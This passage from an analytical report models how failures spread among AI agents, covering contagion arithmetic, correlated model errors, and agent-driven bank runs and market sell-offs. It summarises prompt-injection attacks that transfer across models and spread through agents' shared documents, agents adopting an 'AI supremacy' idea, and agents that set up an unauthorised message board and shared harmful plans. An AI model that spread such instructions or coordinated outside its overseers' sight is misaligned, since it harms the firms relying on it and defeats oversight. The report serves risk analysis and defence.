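This calculation assumes that each agent still has six links, all inside its own group. In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee assume instead that segmentation removes the links between groups without replacing them. If an agent's six links were spread evenly over all five groups, it keeps 1.2 of them. The branching ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.3, and the average outbreak is 1.4 agents.

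The benefit therefore depends on where the links were. If agents mostly deal with others in their own department, dividing the firm by department removes few links, and 12% is the better estimate. If every agent can reach a company-wide system, cutting that access could stop outbreaks almost entirely.

The 12% limit also applies only to an outbreak with one starting point. An attacker who gets into three groups can reach 35% of the agents, and one who gets into all five can reach the full 58%. Segmentation still forces the attacker to break into each group separately, provided that the groups have separate credentials and suppliers, so that one stolen key can't open all five.

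The boundaries between groups must also block persuasive messages. If persuasion alone has a branching ratio of 1.2, an outbreak can reach at least 31% of the agents, however many groups the technical network has. Segmenting the links also doesn't protect against a common shock, since five isolated groups will all fail together if they run on the same faulty model.

### Hubs

Nagaraj and Lee's basic calculation assumes a random network, in which most agents have a similar number of links. Real networks often have hubs, such as a central agent that assigns work to hundreds of others. Hubs can cause a large outbreak even when the average number of links seems low enough to be safe.

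Suppose 95% of agents have four links each and 5% have 44. The average is still six, and with a 10% chance of transmission the simple formula gives a branching ratio of 0.6. But hubs have so many links that 37% of all link ends belong to them, so a spreading failure reaches a hub 37% of the time. A hub has 43 other links and compromises 4.3 more agents on average, while an ordinary agent has three others and compromises 0.3. The true branching ratio is:

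0.37 × 4.3 + 0.63 × 0.3 ≈ 1.8

An outbreak that looked certain to die out can therefore spread widely.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested an attack that spreads between agents' memories and found that it spread very unevenly. Of 318 infected agents in 12 runs, 53% infected no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One agent infected 19 others directly. Some of this unevenness arose because agents infected earlier had more uninfected agents left to reach. Even so, the average number of transmissions per agent would reveal little about the few agents that caused most of them.

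A forum that every agent reads has a similar effect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies measured success rates for prompt injection to StockAgent, an academic trading system with such a forum. Each post reaches every other agent, so it reaches more of them as the system grows. With more than ten agents, the branching ratio exceeded one even for the model most resistant to injection. A tenfold increase in the number of agents on the forum would cancel the benefit of making the model ten times harder to hijack.

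Uneven networks do give defenders one advantage. In the example with hubs, securing just the hubs, which are 5% of the agents, would bring the branching ratio well below one. A firm would first have to identify them.

### Agents that imitate one another under stress

Agents can also fail together without sharing a fault or compromising one another. Suppose the furniture maker's procurement agent notices that rival firms' agents are buying extra timber. It expects a shortage and buys extra too, which prompts the other agents to buy even more. Their combined purchases cause the shortage, though each was reasonable on its own.

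Nagaraj and Lee model this by assuming that each agent's harm is the harm it would cause alone plus a fraction of the average harm caused by the others. Suppose each agent would cause harm of 100 alone. If the fraction is 0.1 in calm times, the average harm is *x* = 100 + 0.1*x*, so *x* is about 111. If the fraction rises to 0.6 under stress, *x* = 100 + 0.6*x*, so *x* is 250.

Even if every agent here runs on a different model and has unrelated faults, the average harm more than doubles under stress. If stress occurs 3% of the time, the expected harm is about 115, but the average over the worst 5% of cases is 194, however many agents there are. Using a wider variety of models does not reduce that worst-case average, because the agents all face the same stress and respond by imitating more.

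This result requires imitation to change. If the fraction were always 0.6, average harm would always be about 250, which is high but predictable. Constant imitation still multiplies the harm from any shared fault, by 2.5 in this case.

Separating agents into groups that face different conditions reduces the problem gradually. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, using 16 groups removed about four-fifths of the gap between the expected harm and the harm in the worst 5% of cases. This works only if the groups come under stress at different times, and a general crisis would affect all of them together.

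Nagaraj and Lee describe the rise in imitation under stress as a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models imitated others less often than finance professionals did. Instructions to maximise profit, however, made the models more likely to imitate when imitation was profitable.

More recent evidence gives the conjecture some indirect support. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how often 12 models went along with a group's answer on nine tasks. Models that reliably solved the tasks conformed 10% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment on group pressure. But each model tended to conform more on the harder tasks. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites earlier studies that also link conformity to a model's uncertainty. One found that wrong groups misled a model more than correct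 groups helped it.

It is reasonable to expect agents to imitate one another more in a crisis, because good information is often scarce then. But a crisis differs from a hard question, so researchers could test this directly by giving agents less time or conflicting evidence and measuring whether they copy one another more.

This kind of failure could also threaten essential services. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider an electricity network in which AI agents trade power. In one scenario, the agents copy one another and make the market volatile. They also warn that a mistake in a grid run by many separate AI systems could cause a widespread blackout. These scenarios are imagined, and are meant to identify risks rather than estimate their likelihood.

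### Is prevention the only defence?

Nagaraj and Lee extend their result about irreversible harm to cover many agents instead of one. As with one agent, monitoring and repair cannot reduce the risk. Only structural changes can, such as taking the dangerous action away from agents or making fewer of them depend on the same component.

The proof again assumes that review cannot block the action in advance. Nagaraj and Lee accept that prevention becomes partly replaceable when review can do so. In the earlier example, a check that stopped 89% of the harm from a bad update would reduce the expected shortfall from 0.2*M* to 0.022*M*.

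A check on AI agents may work worse than usual during a widespread failure. If it runs on the same model as the agents, a bad update could disable both. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more monitors does not help if they all miss the same problems.

Human reviewers would not share the model's fault, but they could run out of time. A manager who can check 50 payments a day can handle the usual 30, but if a bad update produces 500 doubtful payments in one day, 450 go unchecked. The finance system should hold those payments until someone can review them, which stops the wrong payments but delays the correct ones.

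Fast detection can also limit contagion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the branching ratio into the number of contacts per day, the number of days an agent stays compromised, and the chances that the harmful message arrives, works and persists. Suppose a compromised agent makes 10 contacts a day for two days, and the message has a 50% chance of arriving, a 30% chance of working and a 50% chance of persisting. The branching ratio is then 10 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the firm finds compromised agents and revokes their credentials within one day, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the average outbreak is four agents.

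Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion is therefore too strong as a general rule. Detection can still protect firms that the failure has not yet reached, but only if it is faster than the failure's spread. No security team could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

### What nobody has measured

The inputs to these models are mostly invented. Nagaraj and Lee say that theirs are illustrative and that estimating real ones is the main unsolved problem. Shared failures are so rare that past experience is little help in estimating how likely they are. If the true chance of one were 1% a month, there would still be about a 70% chance of seeing none in three years. Three years without one would not rule out even a 7% monthly chance.

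A count of failures would not show the route either. If 300 furniture makers' agents overpaid in the same week, the cause might be a bad update, a compromise spreading from agent to agent, or agents copying one another's prices. Each cause needs a different remedy, because separating the agents would not fix a bad update and changing models would do little to stop agents copying prices.

The models also count affected agents rather than interrupted services, so they cannot show whether an outbreak would be systemic. To estimate that, researchers would need to know what the agents do, how long essential services can run without them, and how likely agents at different firms are to make the same mistake. Researchers have begun to measure only the last of these.

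## How alike are the failures of different firms' agents?

Choosing different models would probably do less than it seems to keep firms from failing together, because models from separate companies often make the same mistakes and are vulnerable to the same attacks. Most of the evidence comes from test questions and simulations, though, and those conditions are very different from those in thousands of firms with their own data and permissions.

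*Algorithmic monoculture* is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm, or on very similar ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) summarises their proof that society can end up worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is better than each alternative. Suppose ten employers each screen job applicants with a different imperfect method. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may still get a job with another. If all ten switch to the same, more accurate program, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but an applicant the program wrongly rejects is turned away by all ten.

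### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 12,032 questions and the other with 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

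| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If models chose among wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about seven percentage points on the first leaderboard and two on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies.

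Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' interview decisions had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. The gap shows that firms can make very similar decisions even when they choose their models separately, though it is not all error, since some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the work.

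### What counts as chance

Models can agree more often than random guessing predicts even if they have nothing in common. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 40 (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose half the questions are easy, with a 5% chance of error, and half are hard, with a 35% chance. Each model still gets 200 wrong, but both are wrong on about 63, because most of their errors are on the hard questions.

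Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the models that err and the others attract 15% each, two unrelated models that both err will choose the same one 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² ≈ 54% of the time. That is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from both leaderboards and allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative. They also found that this correction can hide shared errors. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors looked almost unrelated, because the method classed any question those models all failed as hard. The correlation appeared only when they added other companies' models. If every model on the market had the same blind spot, the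 method would attribute the resulting errors to hard questions.

Models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the question or its answer key is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Why different firms' agents make the same error matters to a business mainly when it is choosing a remedy. Switching to a different model could help if the cause is a flaw in training, but would do little if the cause is an invoice that is hard for any model to read.

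Newer models still share errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible, and which accounts for tempting wrong answers. They also measured how similar the models' ordinary writing was by testing how much a compression program could shrink two models' texts together, since it can use patterns the texts share.

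The pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.17 for shared errors, and the pairs with the least similar scored 0.09. Shared errors did not vary in this way with how similar the models' answers were in meaning. A firm that wants an independent backup might therefore do better to compare how candidate models write than to simply pick one from a different company. However, even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Some of that excess may come from hard questions, because the correction for chance uses each model's overall error rate.

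### Shared failures among agents

Two experiments in 2026 tested agents on tasks instead of quiz questions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gave pairs of agents 18,000 retail and finance jobs, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the results. The first agent in each pair always ran on the same small open model from Mistral, while the second agent's model varied.

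| Second agent's model | Both failed | Expected if unrelated | Both failed, when either did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90% |
| Smaller model, same company | 38.2% | 19.9% | 74% |
| Different company's model | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79% |

Using a different model reduced the overlap in failures, but using one from a different company did not reliably reduce it further. The 74% figure is low partly because the smaller model often failed alone. The first agent handed its work to the second, so it may have passed on some of its failures. This cannot fully explain the pattern, which also appeared in two other arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work.

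Both agents failed more than a third of the jobs, which is far more than a business would tolerate. Much of the overlap in their failures may come from types of job that neither model could do. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a second agent is a poor check on the first more strongly than the claim that competent agents at two firms would fail together.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used more capable agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program and often made the same errors. Five coding products running 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test and went on to a million test cases.

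At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. These matching failures occurred across products and languages.

Using different programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues had three programs vote on each answer, average failures fell from 387 per million to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed errors that only one program made, but not errors caused by a fault that two of the three shared.

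A larger study supports the same conclusion. Nogueira and colleagues tested code from 12 models on 224 problems, and voting among five programs improved results by less than half as much as it could have if the programs' failures had been unrelated, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). It is less clear whether better models will make the problem worse. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, while Kim and colleagues found the opposite on quiz questions.

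One way to express such overlap is as the number of independent agents that a group is worth. For *N* agents whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that ran on the same small open model. Ten of them were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 10,000 would be equivalent to only about 1.5.

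The errors of different companies' models can also be highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures need careful interpretation, because the models may have seen some of the answers in training. High correlations are also to be expected statistically, because two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors.

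Together, these results raise the estimate of how many agents would fail on the same difficult case. They are weak evidence about how likely a bad update is, because none of the tests measured what happens when a provider changes a model.

### Attacks that work on several models

The best data on shared weaknesses come from the prompt-injection competition that Gray Swan ran with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model and tried them on all 13 models in the competition and two others.

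Attacks that beat a strong model usually beat weaker ones too. Only 44 of the attacks came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but they worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks rarely transferred from weaker models to stronger ones, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

An attack can therefore reach more firms than any one model's market share suggests. Suppose 1,000 firms receive the same hidden message, and 400 of them use the model the attacker practised on. If a successful attack works half the time when repeated on that model, it hijacks 200 agents. If it also works on 44 to 81% of the other 600, it hijacks between 464 and 686 agents in total.

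These rates are probably higher than real firms would see. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation before they wrote the attack, and some adapted an attack on one model for use on another. The 44 attacks are also a small sample from late 2025, and newer models may differ. In the full set, 16% of attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some attacks still worked when the task changed. One group of 63 messages, with only minor differences in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with such a message would need to know much less about each firm.

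### Harmful instructions that pass between agents

In 2024, researchers showed that agents could infect one another. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee and Tiwari in which a compromised agent copied a malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, a doctored image spread from agent to agent. Other researchers planted false knowledge in agents and made those agents more persuasive.

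More recent experiments use newer models and more realistic settings. *Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closest to testing a failure that spreads between separate firms. It simulated people in settings such as customer support and healthcare administration, each with an assistant that had its own memory and files. The assistants could not contact one another and only read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. The researchers planted one poisoned document and followed what happened.

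In the larger simulations, the harmful instruction reached 60 to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight hand-offs. That corresponds to a branching ratio of roughly 1.5 to 2 under the formula for outbreaks in a random network. The conversion is imprecise because the simulated networks were small and the researchers had set the pattern of exchanges.

The main version of the attack also needed the assistants to contact a server that the attacker controlled, so a firm that lets its agents reach only approved addresses would block it. When the assistants had to pass the instruction on from memory alone, they tended to shorten or garble it.

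Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether agents would adopt an idea and persuade others of it. They put one agent that already held the idea in a team of six writing software. Some models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, adopted a belief in AI supremacy over humans, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. The idea also spread much less when it had to pass through an intermediate agent to reach the rest of the team.

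In a second test, pairs of agents met briefly, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in files. Some ideas survived ten hand-offs, while others kept spreading but changed on the way; a message about American dominance became a note about the computer's operating system. An agent with a short warning in its standing instructions was almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

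A mixture of models could therefore slow an outbreak. If half of all agents ran on a model immune to a particular message, a branching ratio of 1.5 to 2 would fall to between 0.75 and 1, and a large outbreak would become unlikely. *Share-Borne AI Virus* offers some support for this, since its attack needed separate tuning for each model. The mixture would help much less against a message that works on many models.

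Agents have also exchanged harmful strategies outside experiments. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that found about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board that OpenAI's agents had set up without permission. Nobody has established how so many agents found the board. The case shows that agents can share a harmful plan on a large scale, but because they all belonged to one company, it doesn't show that they would accept one from another firm's agent.

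### Shared providers and connections

Agents with unrelated errors can still fail together if they depend on the same supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which large cloud companies provide general AI capabilities and other organisations build specialised products on them. A bank may buy such a product from a small vendor without knowing much about the companies behind it. The paper, which was funded by Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, explains why firms are likely to depend on a few suppliers, but it does not count how many firms depend on each one.

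A count of how many firms use each model provider would change the estimate of how far a failure would spread more than most of the laboratory results would. If 10,000 firms run agents and the largest provider serves 20% of them, an outage there stops 2,000 firms' agents. If it serves 60%, the outage stops 6,000.

Counting only model providers could also be misleading. Tieman and Markou, for example, tested 38 different models but reached 29 of them through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. Two of the models chosen at random would share a connection 59% of the time. This arrangement was convenient for research, and businesses may connect differently. But when a thief stole the tokens of one chat agent, Drift, more than 700 organisations were potentially exposed, whatever models they used elsewhere.

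A useful survey would therefore include separate questions about each firm's model, cloud and connection software, and about whether the firm could keep working without each one. It would also need to give more weight to firms that provide essential services.

### Different permissions, data and prompts

Most of these experiments gave every model the same task. Real firms write their own instructions, hold different records and give their agents different access, all of which could make failures less alike. Tieman and Markou argue that researchers should compare whole agents, including their tools and memory, because the model is only one part.

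Different prompts alone may not make agents' failures much less alike. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, pairs of programs written under various prompting strategies had similarity scores between 1.98 and 2.08, close to the overall average of 2.04. But those programs all had to solve the same problems, and two firms' prompts may describe different jobs.

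Permissions probably make a bigger difference, because they determine whether a mistake causes harm. Suppose a hidden message could hijack the procurement agents of 600 out of 1,000 firms. If half of those 600 agents read email from strangers, and a fifth of that half can pay without approval, the attacker gets money from about 60 firms.

This assumes that each firm chose its settings independently. If all 1,000 bought the same product and kept its default settings, the attacker would get money from 600 firms or from none, depending on what the vendor had chosen. Researchers could test this by sending the same faulty invoice or hidden message to copies of many firms' agents, each with its firm's actual permissions.

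## Could AI agents destabilise banks and markets?

AI agents could destabilise banks and markets, but few yet have the authority to move deposits or trade on their own. If many did, customers' agents might withdraw deposits faster than a bank could raise cash, and investors' agents might sell at the same time and push prices down. Central bankers have described both dangers, and one researcher has simulated the market sell-off in detail.

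### A bank run in minutes

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit and keeps the rest in cash or in assets it can sell quickly. In a bank run, many customers try to withdraw their money at once, often because each fears that the others will withdraw first. The bank can then fail even if its loans are sound, because it can't turn them into cash in time.

Bank runs had already become faster without AI. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank in New York failed two days after that. Customers had looked for other banks with similar weaknesses, so the run spread without any technical link between the banks.

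Until now, customers have had to order each bank transfer themselves, but Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in Milan on 16 November that AI agents could start doing it for them (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports his argument that an agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of trouble at a bank, and move the money immediately. If many customers had similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before the bank could arrange funding or regulators could step in.

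Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in cash. After bad news, customers holding $40 billion of those deposits decide to withdraw them. The bank can borrow against its bonds and loans, but that money only starts to arrive two hours after the run begins, at $5 billion an hour.

If they withdraw it evenly over 16 banking hours, the bank loses $2.5 billion an hour. It still has $10 billion when the borrowed money starts to arrive, and from then on more comes in than goes out. If agents move the same $40 billion in half an hour, the bank runs out of cash after 11 minutes. For a run that lasts *T* hours, where *T* is at least two, the bank survives if:

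15 + 5 × (*T* − 2) ≥ 40

This bank can therefore survive a run that takes seven hours or more, but not a faster one.

The speed of withdrawals matters only if they exceed the bank's cash. If agents controlled 10% of the deposits, they could withdraw at most $10 billion, which the bank could pay however quickly they acted. The danger depends on how much money agents control and how much of it would move in response to the same news.

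Deposit insurance removes much of the reason to run. It covers up to $250,000 per customer at each American bank, so a sensible agent would have no need to move a small saver's money to safety. But more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. Even insured customers might want a better rate, and banks depend on people who don't bother to switch. Agents that moved money for every small difference in rates would make deposits less stable even in calm times. They might also help a bank that was short of cash, because it could attract deposits quickly by raising its rate, unless the agents treated the high rate as a sign of distress.

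US congressman Bill Foster told regulators in June that with AI agents, Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds, according to Banking Dive. That is probably an exaggeration, because some payment systems limit the size of transfers and others close overnight. But in the example above, minutes would be fast enough.

Barr said large banks had already found agents attempting transactions when the bank could not verify the agent or the customer's consent. He named no banks and gave no number of cases. Among other safeguards, he wants banks to check for consent to each specific action. If that meant asking the customer every time, it would also slow a bank run, because each withdrawal would have to wait for the customer to respond, but it would remove much of the convenience of having an agent.

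### How a market fall could feed on itself

Investors following similar formulas have helped to worsen a crash before. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, recalls that in October 1987 investors held $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a method that sold shares as prices fell. The method was meant to protect each investor, but the combined selling helped to deepen the crash.

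A modern equivalent is the volatility target, a rule that reduces a client's shareholding when prices start to swing more widely. Suppose a client has $10,000, including $6,000 in shares, and the agent targets a portfolio volatility of 12% a year. If market turmoil doubles the agent's estimate of volatility to 24%, the agent sells half the shares, or $3,000 worth. A million such clients would sell $3 billion at about the same time, because the same turmoil would raise all their agents' estimates.

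These sales lower prices, which can trigger further rules, such as one that halves a client's shareholding after a 15% loss. If each 1% fall leads to another 0.5%, an initial 1% fall grows to 2%, and if each leads to another 0.8%, it grows to 5%. The arithmetic is the same as for the branching ratio.

Agents could also sell at the same time without such rules, if their models interpret the news in the same way. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's concern about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. A flaw in those models, or false information fed to them, could affect many traders at once. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", especially if their objectives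 had drifted from the original ones.

### A simulation of automated wealth management

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated what the paper calls the "agentic wealth layer", in which an agent manages each client's savings. The simulated market consists of 20 large American stocks and cash. Kohli generated its underlying price movements by resampling real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, in blocks averaging 20 days to preserve calm and turbulent periods.

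Each agent forms a view of each stock, chooses an allocation, runs a risk check and trades. Half the agents have a volatility target, and 30% have a rule that halves their shareholding after a 15% loss. Their combined orders move prices in proportion to the square root of the amount traded, so four times as much selling causes twice the fall.

Kohli took the model providers' market shares from chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%, and an estimate of how often different companies' models agree from an earlier trading study. On these figures, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the number to only 3.5.

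The main result is that, in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents caused falls of more than 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These thresholds were 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as those for a conventional automated adviser that had the same views and reviewed each client once a month. Kohli ran each setting only three times, so that ratio is uncertain.

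Falls of 1 or 2% are common in stock markets and rarely harm the economy. Kohli's replays of past crises are more worrying. With agents managing 10% of the market, the crash of early 2020 was 8.6 percentage points deeper than the original fall of 39.7%. The 2008 fall was 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and started buying back before the market reached its lowest point. Agents therefore seem most dangerous in fast crashes.

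Each sale did little to trigger others. Even in a harsher version that Kohli tested, where every agent had risk rules and prices fell in direct proportion to selling, each 1% fall led to a further fall of only about 0.06%. Most of the damage seems to have come from agents selling at the same time rather than in response to each other's sales.

### Shared models or shared rules?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more agents cannot reduce the danger of a shared model. On market crashes, however, Kohli finds that reliance on a few models leads agents to crowd into the same stocks but does not cause market-wide selling.

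The finding on market-wide selling holds up within the simulation, where falls were no larger with one provider than with many. When agents acted strongly on their views, the fall was 1.4% with a single provider and 2.1% with fully independent views. An agent acting on its views mostly moves money from one stock to another, whereas its risk rules can make it cut all its shareholdings at once.

The evidence on crowding is weaker than Kohli's section headings suggest. Price distortions in individual stocks, relative to the market, grew by about a third when agents acted more strongly on their views and shrank by 10 to 15% when the views were more personal to each client. But replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced the distortions by only about 5% when agents acted strongly on their views, and made no measurable difference otherwise.

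Kohli also compared ways to reduce market-wide falls:

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change |
| Views more personal to each client | Up to 6% larger |
| Random variation added to each agent's views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Cap on agents' total trading once it passes a threshold | 35% smaller |
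| Different settings for each client's risk rules | 52% smaller |
| Last three combined | 63% smaller |

Measures that act on the agents' rules and trading worked better than those that act on their views, and the combination had no measurable cost for clients. Varying the settings worked best for volatility targets, and slower trading for rules triggered by losses.

Concentration did matter when a model itself went wrong. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider's agents made the same error, as they might after a false news report, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the providers' shares.

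Nagaraj and Lee's warning therefore applies best to a bad update or a compromised model, where using several providers limits the damage. In a sell-off that starts with real news, varying the agents' rules should help more.

This distinction depends on Kohli's assumption that risk rules are set separately from the choice of model, and that assumption may prove wrong. If millions of clients asked the same model to choose their loss limits, it might give most of them the same round number. Reliance on one model would then cause the synchronised selling that Kohli attributes to rules. Researchers could test this by asking several models to write risk rules for a varied set of clients.

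Kohli's agents also follow programmed rules and are not language models. The simulation has no bonds, borrowed money or professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell before the agents do. Its results are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting a crash. Breeden said the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, were experimenting with simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding. One of the projects she cited uses agents based on language models.

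### Reasons for doubt

One argument against alarm is that agents have little authority. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. But in a survey this year, only 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over trades or investment recommendations.

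Barr said that, as far as he knew, traders were not yet widely using generative AI to trade autonomously. Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work, such as research, and that shoppers who used agents still usually made the final payment themselves. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) lists fraud detection and customer service among the ways financial firms already use agents.

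Neither Breeden's speech nor the press accounts of Barr's mention a market fall or bank run caused by language-model agents. Few agents are allowed to trade, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if many were.

American stock exchanges also halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, except near the close. Kohli included a version of this halt, and it began to take effect only in the harsher test. A halt would not prevent the smaller falls in the main simulation, but it would interrupt a severe crash and give buyers time to return. Banks have no equivalent for deposits, because a bank that stops paying its customers has in effect failed.

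Human approval slows agents down but does not stop them from all giving the same advice. If a million people receive a recommendation to sell on the same morning, many may approve it within the hour. Breeden also doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does.

People herd too, and agents might do so less. In the Hansen and Lee experiment mentioned earlier, language models imitated others less often than finance professionals did. If that held in real markets, replacing nervous investors with agents could make some crashes milder.

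Much of the official concern about AI involves dangers other than agents causing runs or sell-offs. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November stability report named AI as a salient risk. Their worries included cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing profits from AI, so the figure does not measure how many fear agent-driven runs or sell-offs. Breeden's most immediate concern was AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

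Financial firms could also suddenly lose access to the models their agents run on. Lagarde described how a US export-control order in June led one provider to suspend two advanced models, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. Access to one model returned weeks later, while the other remained limited to organisations vetted by the US government. The Brussels Times mentions no bank that had to stop a service as a result. A similar suspension could do more harm once banks rely on agents for essential work.

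### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations to its members, which include central banks and finance ministries. On 10 June, the FSB (2026) published a draft report with a "menu" of 12 practices that financial firms could apply when they adopt AI.

The first four practices concern how a firm's leaders govern AI, including who is responsible for it. The next six cover its development and use, from the choice of model and data to human oversight, and the last two cover cyber security and outside suppliers.

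The final version appeared on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB had strengthened its advice on agents, partly because more financial firms wanted to use them. The FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. For example, a bank might let an agent answer questions about a loan but require approval before the agent changes the repayment terms.

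The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final report adds that an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A firm that follows this advice would have to reconsider its approval triggers after such a change.

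None of the practices is binding. When it released the draft, the FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them, but national regulators would have to turn them into rules to make them mandatory.

The practices also poorly suit the two dangers described here, because they concern how each firm manages the AI it uses. A bank could follow all 12 and still face a run by its customers' agents, which it does not control. Each wealth-management firm could choose a sensible loss limit for its clients, and their agents could still all sell on the same day. In both cases the agents would be doing what their owners wanted, so a firm that looked only for misbehaving agents would find nothing wrong.

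### Health care, energy and logistics

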